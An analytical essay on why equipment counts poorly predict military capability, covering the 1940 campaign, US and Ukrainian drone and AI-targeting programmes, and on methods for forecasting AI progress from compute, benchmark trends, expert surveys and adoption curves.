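Germany had no clear lead in tanks on the western front in May 1940 by either of two counts. *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (Doughty, 1974) lists about 2,430 French tanks and 2,439 German ones, excluding command vehicles. *WWII Myths* (2013), a history blog that relies on Karl-Heinz Frieser's book *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, gives a wider count that favours the Allies. It lists 4,204 Allied tanks, including 3,254 French ones on the north-eastern front, and 2,582 German tanks, 57% of which were light tanks with only machine guns or a 20-millimetre gun.

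Germany concentrated its ten armoured divisions in a few large formations, while France spread three armoured divisions, three mechanised divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies. German tanks also had radios, which most French tanks lacked, so German commanders could direct them together during a battle.

A simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War shows why concentration matters so much. It assumes that every tank can fire at any enemy tank and that all the tanks are equally good. When the larger force has destroyed the smaller one, it still has:

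survivors = √(larger force² − smaller force²)

Suppose two sides have 100 tanks each. One side keeps its tanks together, and the other sends four groups of 25, one after another. Under Lanchester's square law, the concentrated side destroys all 100 enemy tanks and ends with √(100² − 4 × 25²), or about 87, of its own. Real battles in 1940 were much less orderly, and German tanks often avoided fighting other tanks, but the model shows that forces of equal size can get very different results depending on how they are used.

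French politics helps explain why the army didn't concentrate the tanks it had. France relied on the "nation in arms", a mass of citizen-soldiers, for its defence. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, argued that tanks required professional soldiers and proposed an armoured force of 100,000 professional volunteers. Many politicians feared that a professional army would threaten the republic or start a war. According to Doughty, France therefore rejected the plan without properly considering what massed tanks could do.

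In *Trying Not to Lose It*, Shuster (2023) puts more of the blame on the Allied plan. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, sent his most mobile forces into Belgium and the Netherlands, and the Germans broke through his weak centre near Sedan. Gamelin was preoccupied with Germany's larger number of divisions, and his wish to add Belgian and Dutch divisions to his own side helped lead him into the trap.

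Equipment still mattered. Germany had about 5,600 aircraft for the campaign and the Allies had fewer than 3,000, so the two sides were equal only on the ground.

### Skill, money and reorganisation

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how a force fights usually matters more than how much equipment it has. Since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that troops who move in the open tend to die before they can use their own weapons. Armies survive by using methods that Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover, suppress the enemy with supporting fire and move in small groups that can act on their own. Defenders place their positions in depth and keep troops in reserve. These methods are hard to learn, and armies that haven't mastered them suffer more as weapons improve.

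In Operation Goodwood, one of Biddle's cases, British armoured divisions attacked near Caen in July 1944 with far more tanks than the Germans and enormous air support. They advanced in dense, exposed columns against a deep defence and failed to break through. Biddle also found that common measures of national strength, such as population and military spending, predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than chance.

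The main difficulty with Biddle's theory is measuring skill before a war. Exercises offer some evidence, but an analyst who judges an army's skill by whether it won can't then use skill to explain the victory. Skill also depends partly on material, because training uses fuel, ammunition and instructors' time, which rich countries can more easily afford. And the theory concerns conventional land battles rather than whole wars. Germany used its tanks skilfully in 1940 but lost the war to countries that could build far more of them.

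Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that whether armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much the organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies have built effective carrier fleets. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganisation of the rest of the armed forces. Suicide bombing is cheap, but militant groups with settled methods found it harder to adopt than newer groups did.

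Horowitz estimates an organisation's ability to change from signs such as its age, its willingness to experiment and how narrowly it defines its main task. These measures are rough, and his theory is based on only a few major innovations. It may also understate how much necessity drives change. Ukraine's senior commanders at first resisted small attack drones as too crude, but accepted them when frontline troops needed them to avoid losing more territory.

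The theory suggests considering an AI system's price separately from the disruption it causes. A licence for a language model costs far less than a warship, but using the model to plan attacks may mean changing who makes decisions, who checks them and how quickly they act.

### How the US Army rates a unit

Armed forces look at more than equipment when they assess their units. The US Army rates each unit from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on its people, its training, the equipment it holds and the condition of that equipment. Under Army Regulation 220-1, the unit's overall rating is normally the worst of the four, although its commander can adjust it. Similarly, an AI system's technology readiness level is that of its least mature part.

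Suppose an Army drone company has too few drones and hardly any trained crews. The table compares what happens if the Army buys more drones, trains the crews or does both.

| Area | Now | More drones | Trained crews | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment held | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Equipment condition | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Overall | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

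Buying drones alone doesn't raise the company's overall rating. It might even make the company less ready, since the same mechanics would have more aircraft to maintain. But once the company has trained its crews, the shortage of drones becomes the limit, and the same purchase raises the rating. How well a drone budget indicates a unit's readiness therefore depends on what else the unit lacks.

These ratings compare a unit with its official design, so they can't show whether the design is right. In May 1940, a French tank battalion with all its required tanks, crew and training might have earned the top rating of 1 and still have been in the wrong place and following a bad plan.

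When the US military adopts a new way of fighting, it uses a checklist to identify what else must change: doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists these eight elements without applying them one by one, but its evidence on drones includes an example of each.

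| Element | What it covers | A gap in the US drone effort |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The agreed and taught way of fighting | Units received drones from a major programme without guidance on how to use them |
| Organisation | Who owns and commands the system | Infantry valued the Shadow drone for reconnaissance, but helicopter units found it a burden |
| Training | What people must practise | The Army's new course on small drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective |
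| Materiel | Equipment and supplies | American makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths |
| Leadership and education | What officers learn and what earns promotion | Careers reward avoiding failure more than successful experiments |
| Personnel | Who does the work, at what rank and pay | Army drone operators have lower pay than helicopter pilots and must also do routine chores |
| Facilities | Bases, ranges and workshops | Most training areas can't support routine flying and crashing |
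| Policy | Rules and legal limits | The military has no rules of engagement for autonomous systems |

Hardware figures cover only the materiel row. The other seven rows are the military equivalent of the complementary investment that firms need, and a defence budget doesn't record most of them separately.

### What slows AI in the US military

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units and human oversight. He draws on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Department of Defense, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. These sources give him good evidence of how programmes fail inside a unit, but he doesn't measure how much delay each obstacle causes. He studied autonomous drones partly because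 they are among the hardest applications, so his findings may overstate the difficulty of adopting AI software that runs on an ordinary computer.

His most detailed example comes from his own experience. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander recalled that missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% for either working alone. The Army began a similar pairing in 2014 with the Shadow, an older reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could handle. Helicopter crews were also too busy to deal with its technical problems.

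Some units deployed without their Shadow drones. But the Army kept the programme until 2025, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for persisting with it. Anyone counting paired helicopters and drones would have seen progress for a decade, because junior officers had few ways to report that the pairing didn't work.

Spending was also a poor guide to what the Replicator Initiative, launched by the US defence department in 2023, would deliver. The goal was several thousand autonomous systems within 18–24 months, but only hundreds had been delivered by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. At those prices, $100 million buys about 1,000 Switchblades or more than 100,000 of the cheaper drones.

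Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause. The money came through the existing services, which insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its warhead. Weak industrial capacity also contributed.

Steckler expects that a major war with a country such as China would quickly overcome most political and bureaucratic resistance, but factories, supplies of components and trained units would still take years to build. An army's stock of drones on the first day of a war may therefore matter less than whether it has trained with them and can replace them.

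### Why a count of targets proves little

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helps American forces find and select targets in images and other intelligence. Steckler reports an official's claim that the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with its image-recognition software, and 5,000 after Palantir added Anthropic's Claude. The official works for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is closely involved in Maven, and no independent source has confirmed the figures.

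If they are right, the increase is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in evaluations from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Kane and Chaudhry know of no newer public figure, so Maven may have improved a lot since then or not at all.

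Suppose those rates applied to the daily counts, with no further checks. Analysts would identify 84 of 100 objects correctly and make 16 errors, while Maven would identify 3,000 of 5,000 correctly and make 2,000 errors. That is about 36 times as many correct identifications, but 125 times as many errors. The benefit of speed therefore depends on further checks. People do check Maven's suggestions before an attack, so these figures don't estimate the number of mistaken strikes.

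Armed forces need people and time to check targets. American doctrine requires positive identification of a target, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review. If this took 30 minutes of staff time per target, checking 5,000 targets in one eight-hour shift would require more than 300 people. At 20 seconds per target, four people could do it, and the count of processed targets would be the same. Kane and Chaudhry cite a report by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom the Lavender system had flagged as a suspected militant, though Israel's military disputes parts of that account.

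Aircraft, munitions, approvals or the supply of worthwhile targets, rather than Maven's processing capacity, may have limited the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of 342 a day, or about 7% of Maven's claimed daily capacity of 5,000. Raising that capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 might therefore have added few strikes, although the faster processing could have helped during the most intense hours.

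The number of targets struck is also a poor measure of military effect, because one command post may matter more than a hundred empty buildings. A force under pressure to raise its count can add less important targets. Steckler says the bombing of Iran struggled to achieve its strategic aims despite its scale, and he compares it with Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of attack flights didn't bring victory.

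Old or scattered data can cause errors that neither chips nor a better model will fix. One American strike in Iran hit a school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than one error by an AI system. The strike is under formal investigation.

### Ukraine's people and feedback

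Ukraine produces hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day, but it has also built an organisation to operate and improve them. It has over 30 training centres and trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The US Army's new course runs six times a year, so even with 100 students in each class it would train only 600. The Marine Corps has its own courses, and the United States isn't fighting Ukraine's war, but a count of drones doesn't capture this gap in pilot training. Steckler cites an analyst who attributes at least 80% of a drone mission's success to the pilot.

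*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how new equipment reaches Ukrainian units. Civilian donors pay for urgent needs within days, and the state programme Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Engineers work close to the front and update software based on soldiers' feedback. Ukraine has also cut the approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that "we simply stop using" a cheap system if it goes wrong.

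Even a country fighting for its survival can need months to learn to use expensive equipment after it arrives. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send Ukraine F-16 fighter jets, and Ukrainian pilots started training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently.

Ruzic compares three peacetime ways of adopting military AI and treats Ukraine as a separate wartime case. Western armed forces put reliability, legal compliance and thorough testing first, and typically take 5–10 years to field a system. Russia accepts more failures and changes weapons within weeks of seeing them in combat. He argues that China combines a strong commercial technology industry with central direction and rapid experiments. The evidence for China is the weakest of the three, because outsiders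 can see its exercises and published doctrine but little of how its military buys and improves weapons.

Russia's Lancet, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, is his main example of the second approach. Each costs $30,000–35,000 and can destroy equipment worth millions. Ruzic therefore wants armed forces to judge weapons by their cost per effect:

cost per effect = total cost / number of confirmed effects

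A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 munition that destroys one. That comparison assumes every munition hits. At the 77.7% hit rate that Russia claims for the Lancet, the munition's cost rises to about $39,000 per hit, and at a 10% hit rate it would be $300,000, the same as the Reaper's. Cost per effect also leaves out the Reaper's ability to watch an area for hours. It improves on a simple count of weapons, but it requires honest combat data and, like Maven's totals, counts every destroyed target as equally valuable.

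Steckler's account of what Replicator delivered by its deadline is evidence against Ruzic's claim that the program proves the Pentagon can move quickly. It is much better evidence than the 18–24-month schedule, on which Ruzic mainly relies.

### The Pentagon's strategy, money and testing

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive internal rules on testing, contracts and hiring, and it required the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The Pentagon also recognised the problem of organisation, writing that the military must reinvent how it operates rather than only add AI to existing work.

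Kane and Chaudhry support removing unnecessary rules but argue that the department lacks the people, computing facilities, data, testing capacity and security approvals to use AI widely. Waiving a rule can't supply any of these. Security approval for one system can take 12–18 months. If its developer released a new model every four months, three or four newer versions would be out by then. The department also set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects, then missed it without explaining where the projects stood.

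The Pentagon has less testing capacity just when it needs more. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its operational testing office by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%, according to Steckler, though Kane and Chaudhry put the staff cut at roughly half. Either way, the office has far fewer people to test models that change every few months, and the Pentagon relies heavily on companies' own test results.

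Poor testing can slow adoption as well as cause accidents. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. The Navy had the software, but the captain lacked the doctrine and training to trust it. If other captains installed the update but ignored its advice, a count of installed systems would not show this kind of refusal.

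A larger defence budget doesn't necessarily provide more money for AI software. American defence appropriations reached about $1 trillion in 2026, the highest on record. Yet Lackey (2026) says in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the war with Iran drained the accounts that pay for most AI software used by military commands. In June, the White House asked Congress for another $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defence, but set aside no money specifically for such software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details.

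Lackey is an executive at Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he acknowledges that his company could benefit from the money he wants. He also concedes that some of the general funding might reach AI software without a separate budget line. But he points out that the same accounts pay for software, maintenance and training, and that the Navy had already cut exercises and flying hours because of the war. Defence spending can therefore rise while units become less well trained, and a command that buys AI software may have less money left to teach people how to use it.

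### Easy software and large numbers

Armed forces may need to reorganise less for AI than they did for earlier military technology. A tank needs a trained crew, mechanics and fuel, but an officer can ask a language model a question in ordinary English. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, argues that AI now reaches combat in months, well before doctrine and training catch up. Maven went from training its first algorithms to live use in under a year. Developers of Ukraine's Delta system, which combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors, send updates within days to units that are fighting. During one Pacific exercise, an American soldier improved his targeting by pairing two kinds of drone without being ordered or taught to do so.

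Software can also replace some of the skill that equipment used to require. Steckler cites a 2025 study that found AI-assisted navigation increased the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though their precision remained low. One Ukrainian company sells an AI guidance module for $300. If the study's results apply to such modules, equipping 1,000 drones would cost $300,000 and get about 750 of them to their targets instead of 150. An army without the modules would need about 5,000 drones, and many more pilot hours, to get the same number to their targets.

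This is a serious objection to treating every new technology like the tank. It is strongest where the software does a narrow job, the user can quickly see whether it worked, and a failure does little harm. It is weaker where a confident answer can lead to the wrong people being killed, because a chat window that makes it easier to ask for a target may not make it easier to recognise a bad one. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, but the crew had misread ambiguous information under stress.

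Unofficial use also has risks. Ukrainian soldiers first coordinated through Telegram and WhatsApp because the apps were convenient, but in 2024 the government banned Telegram from official devices because it feared Russia could use the app to track users. Kreps therefore thinks armed forces still need doctrine and training. She wants them to agree on when an operator may act on an AI recommendation, record how the system reached it, and practise with allies who may use different settings.

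Numbers matter too, especially when neither side can win quickly. In Lanchester's model, a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. A force outnumbered two to one therefore needs weapons four times as effective to stay level, and one outnumbered three to one needs weapons nine times as effective. Better training or software can make up for some shortfalls in numbers, but large ones are very hard to overcome once both armies know how to concentrate their forces. Hardware totals should therefore predict the outcome better in a long war between similarly skilled armies than they did in the six-week campaign of 1940.

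Ukraine's drone use shows how large those totals need to be. At 9,000 drones a day, Ukraine would take only a few hours to use as many as Replicator had delivered by its deadline, though a Switchblade is more sophisticated than most of the drones Ukraine uses. Figures on AI chips and data centres wouldn't show whether the United States could match that rate. Mass-produced drones also depend on batteries, motors, rare earths and large numbers of cheap, older chips, and China leads in making many of these.

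## How do forecasters get from resources to capability and readiness, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasters have to predict what chips, money or weapons will make possible, which they can't count the way an analyst can count the drones Ukraine uses today. Some start with resources and estimate what those resources will produce. Others extend a trend in results, ask experts or look for a similar past case.

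### Compute-based models

The oldest method is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and predict human-level AI for the year when computers can match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

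In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a fuller model around "biological anchors". She worked in three steps:

1. She estimated how much training compute an AI would need to transform the economy. Her lowest anchor was the computation in one human brain up to adulthood, 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Her highest was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP.
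2. She projected three trends: cheaper hardware, larger training budgets, and better algorithms that reduce the compute needed.
3. She found the year in which the largest affordable training run would meet the requirement. The median was 2050.

Cotra's model assumes that biology is a good guide to how much compute an AI needs, but its biological estimates, called anchors, span 17 orders of magnitude. The lowest, to which Cotra gave little weight, was 10^24 FLOP. Developers have since used far more than that without transforming the economy, so that anchor was too low.

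Cotra's growth rates turned out to be a bigger problem. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, while later estimates mostly put the efficiency gain at 3-fold a year or more. Suppose developers need 100 million times more effective compute than they have, and increase their training compute 4.1-fold a year. They would close the gap in about 11 years if the requirement halved every two and a half years, but in only about 7 if efficiency improved 3-fold a year. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040.

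Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) added feedback from AI to AI research. Davidson divided the research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do 20% of them, and then all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which increases effective compute and lets AI take over more. Davidson's settings gave 2040, but newer data on compute and algorithms give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE, a similar model that also covers the wider economy, gives 2034.

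*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says compute-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, but that seems premature. Moravec's forecast of 2010 is the only one of these whose date has passed, and it was wrong. The others look good mainly because they resemble what many forecasters believe now.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the brain with a guess about how much AI research AI can already do. Its main equation is equivalent to:

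share of research automated = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

C is compute and S is algorithmic efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises.

Suppose AI could do a third of the tasks in January 2026. METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If 1/v is 3, near the middle of METR's range, AI can do 99% of the tasks after about six years, in early 2032. If 1/v is 1.5 or 4.2, the ends of the range, AI reaches 99% in early 2029 or late 2034, respectively. This simplified calculation keeps both growth rates constant. In METR's full model, automation speeds up research and compute growth slows after 2029, but the median is also 2032.

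The compute assumption is the easiest to check. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, but Epoch AI points out that the leading developers can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world's total triples, they would use about 80% of it within five years.

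METR describes its other inputs as "basically educated guesses". It also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

### Observational scaling laws

A forecaster who wants to predict a test score can use the results of existing models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, assume that the same few underlying abilities determine every model's scores. Developers then differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. With a single ability, the equations are:

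ability = θ × log₁₀(training compute) + ν

score on a new task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β × ability + α)))

A model family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Each family has its own θ and ν. The task determines β and α, which are the same for every developer.

Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight common tests for 77 models in 21 families. Three factors captured about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first captured nearly 80%. Within most families, the first factor rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but at very different rates. Ten times the compute raised it by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by only 0.13 in Meta's older OPT family.

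The equations also give the compute one model family would need to match another. According to the fitted lines, a Falcon model trained with 10^24 FLOP would reach about 0.43 on the first factor, and a Llama 2 model would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to do the same.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. They chose four tasks on which models had seemed to improve suddenly. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from their mean squared errors.

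| Task | Error when predicting from training compute | Error when predicting from other test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

They also published their curves in May 2024 and compared them with 20 newer models four months later. The curves held up well, and this was a tougher test than most forecasts get because nobody could adjust the curves after publication.

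However, the improvement in the table comes from using test scores instead of compute. The method can forecast one score accurately from several others, but someone has to test the model first. A forecaster who knows only how many chips a developer has would need θ and ν for the developer's next model family, and can't measure them until those models exist. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts can fail if test questions leak into the training data or if efficiency varies within a family.

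### Extending a trend

The simplest method ignores resources and extends a line through past results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found in late 2025 that the best models' combined score was rising by 0.55 a year, and projected a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Ho, Denain and colleagues converted scores into METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time:

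time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58)

The scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. The equation gives about three hours for GPT-5, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Ho, Denain and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Even the definition of a week makes a large difference here. The equation gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 forty-hour working weeks. Small errors in the score also cause larger errors in the horizon, since an extra 0.1 in the score lengthens the horizon by about 45%.

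Extending a trend line assumes that whatever caused the trend will continue at the same pace. Progress could slow if developers can't keep adding compute, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. The AI Futures Project also expects each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that can do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon.

Suppose a model has a 4-hour horizon and the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would bring it to about two years of full-time work.

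| Time needed for each new doubling | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 11 months | 26 months |
| Same as the last | 12 months | 40 months |
| 10% more than the last | 13 months | 64 months |

After nearly a year, the three cases would still be hard to tell apart. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, including one for this effect. METR says that changing that parameter can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff. METR's own model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons.

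### Do time horizons follow compute?

If longer time horizons come from more compute, a slowdown in chip purchases should delay them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the delay with this equation:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so compute growth that falls from fourfold to twofold a year has halved. Suppose horizons double every 7 months while compute grows fourfold a year. If compute growth falls to twofold, horizons will double only every 14 months. The slowdown affects training directly and also leaves researchers with less compute for the experiments that improve algorithms.

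OpenAI projects that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. They calculate a seven-year delay at 80% reliability, because that horizon is shorter to begin with and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The fairly constant growth rates of horizons and OpenAI's compute are weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will appear to move together. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods were the same and only the scale differed. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and tests, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute.

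This supports a link with compute, though it covers only two families and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Most of the horizons were also estimated from other tests. The forecast depends even more on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. If AI agents could find better algorithms without many more experiments, horizons could keep growing quickly while chip purchases slowed.

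An informal analysis, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compares METR's time horizons with Epoch's compute estimates for a wider range of models. Ten times the compute was associated with horizons about 5 times as long overall and 3.2 times as long among four GPT models. The analysis couldn't separate the effect of compute from that of newer models' better algorithms, and release date predicted horizons better than compute did.

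The 5-fold relationship doesn't fit recent progress well either. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the relationship implies that horizons double about every eight and a half months, but the 0.55 annual rise in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* corresponds to a doubling about every four months. More compute probably lengthens horizons, but nobody has found a stable rate for converting one into the other.

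### Experts and earlier technologies

A forecaster can also ask a panel of experts for dates or probabilities and take the median. This works well if the experts' errors are independent and cancel out, but badly if they all overlook the same thing or if their answers depend on how the question is asked.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The median forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, compared with 2060 in the team's survey a year earlier. The median for machines that could do every occupation was 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the 69-year difference between the two 2023 forecasts is hard to justify.

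For readiness, forecasters often borrow the adoption curve of an earlier technology. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off in an S-curve:

share of users = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

In the adoption curve, K is the highest share the technology will reach, r is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the year it reaches half of K. The forecaster fits the curve to early figures and takes any missing values, often K or r, from a technology such as the electric motor.

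The weakness of this method is that K is hard to estimate from early figures. Suppose 1% of firms use AI agents for a certain job this year and 2% do next year. A curve that eventually reaches all firms gives 4.0% for the following year, while one that stops at 20% of firms gives 3.8%. Four years after that, the two forecasts are 41% and 16%, but an ordinary survey couldn't have distinguished the curves at the start.

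AI also changes as people adopt it, so each new market that You and Bye describe may add another S-curve, and nobody knows how many more there will be. OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion during 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the early revenue from GPT-3 would have predicted a small business.

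### Net assessment, exercises and war games

Armed forces can't fit a curve to past wars, because major wars are rare and differ greatly. In a net assessment, analysts compare both sides' forces, doctrine, training, supplies and geography, and look for lasting advantages. The US defence department set up an office for this in 1973. The method assumes that outsiders can judge an army's skill and morale.

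In early 2022, American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days of a Russian invasion. *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) argues that analysts were too impressed by Russia's modern equipment and written doctrine, and that they underestimated Ukraine.

Exercises show what people can do with their equipment if the opposing side is free to win. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance, attacked with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers then restored the ships and restricted what he could do, so the exercise could no longer show whether the American plan would survive a clever opponent.

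War games replace troops with players and rules, so analysts can repeat them under different assumptions. For *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. The invasion failed in most runs, though the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The runs are useful for finding which assumptions change the result, but the share in which Taiwan survived isn't the probability that it would survive a real invasion, because the designers chose the scenarios and combat rules.

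### One estimate from money to a test score

Forecasters who start from resources also have to allow for errors that accumulate at each step. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on AI chips and a forecaster wants to predict its next model's score. The table shows the steps from the spending to the score, with invented but plausible values. An error factor of 2 means the forecaster is 90% sure the true value lies between half and twice the estimate.

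| Step | Assumed value | Error factor | Result | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $25,000 per H100-equivalent | 1.2 | 400,000 H100-equivalents | 1% |
| Operating share | 75% | 1.3 | 300,000 running | 3% |
| Utilisation | 25% of peak | 2 | 7.4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second | 21% |
| Training share | 5% of a year's computation | 2 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 21% |
| Efficiency | 3 times a reference model's | 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 effective FLOP | 53% |

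The factor of 1.3 for the operating share is realistic because Epoch AI's two scenarios for the chips running at the end of 2025 differ by about that much.

If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel. The forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each factor, squares it, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(0.18² + 0.26² + 0.69² + 0.69² + 1.10²) ≈ 1.51

The combined factor is e^1.51, or about 4.5, so effective compute could be anywhere from about 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Knowing the price and the operating share perfectly would reduce the combined factor only to 4.4, while halving the efficiency factor to 1.5 would reduce it to 3.0. A forecaster should therefore usually study a developer's methods before trying to count its chips more precisely.

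The test score is much less uncertain than the compute. Compute is uncertain by a factor of 4.5 either way, which is 0.65 of a tenfold step on a log scale. Each tenfold step adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, so the log-odds are uncertain by about 0.52 either way. If the central forecast is a score of 50%, the range is about 37–63%.

A large percentage error in compute becomes a modest error in the score because the score's log-odds depend on the logarithm of compute. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP adds as much to the log-odds as going from 10^25 to 10^26, although it takes ten times as much extra compute. If all five errors ran in the same direction, effective compute would be wrong by a factor of almost 19, but the score would still range from 27% to 73%.

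These ranges are too narrow because models from the same developer vary widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, that gap corresponds to a 90% error factor of about 11 instead of 3, which widens the score range from 37–63% to about 29–71%. Uncertainty in the 0.79 figure would widen it further.

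The logarithm doesn't shrink errors in time horizons in the same way. If ten times the compute makes horizons 5 times as long, an error of a factor of 4.5 in compute becomes an error of a factor of 2.8 in the horizon. If the forecast is two hours, the actual horizon could be anywhere from 42 minutes to nearly 6 hours.

No comparable formula exists for deployment readiness. Mertens and colleagues could estimate their figure of 0.79 because hundreds of models had scores on the same test. A similar estimate for readiness would require comparable records from hundreds of systems, covering how reliably, safely and cheaply they worked and whether their users were prepared. Readiness also has no natural unit like a percentage of correct answers.

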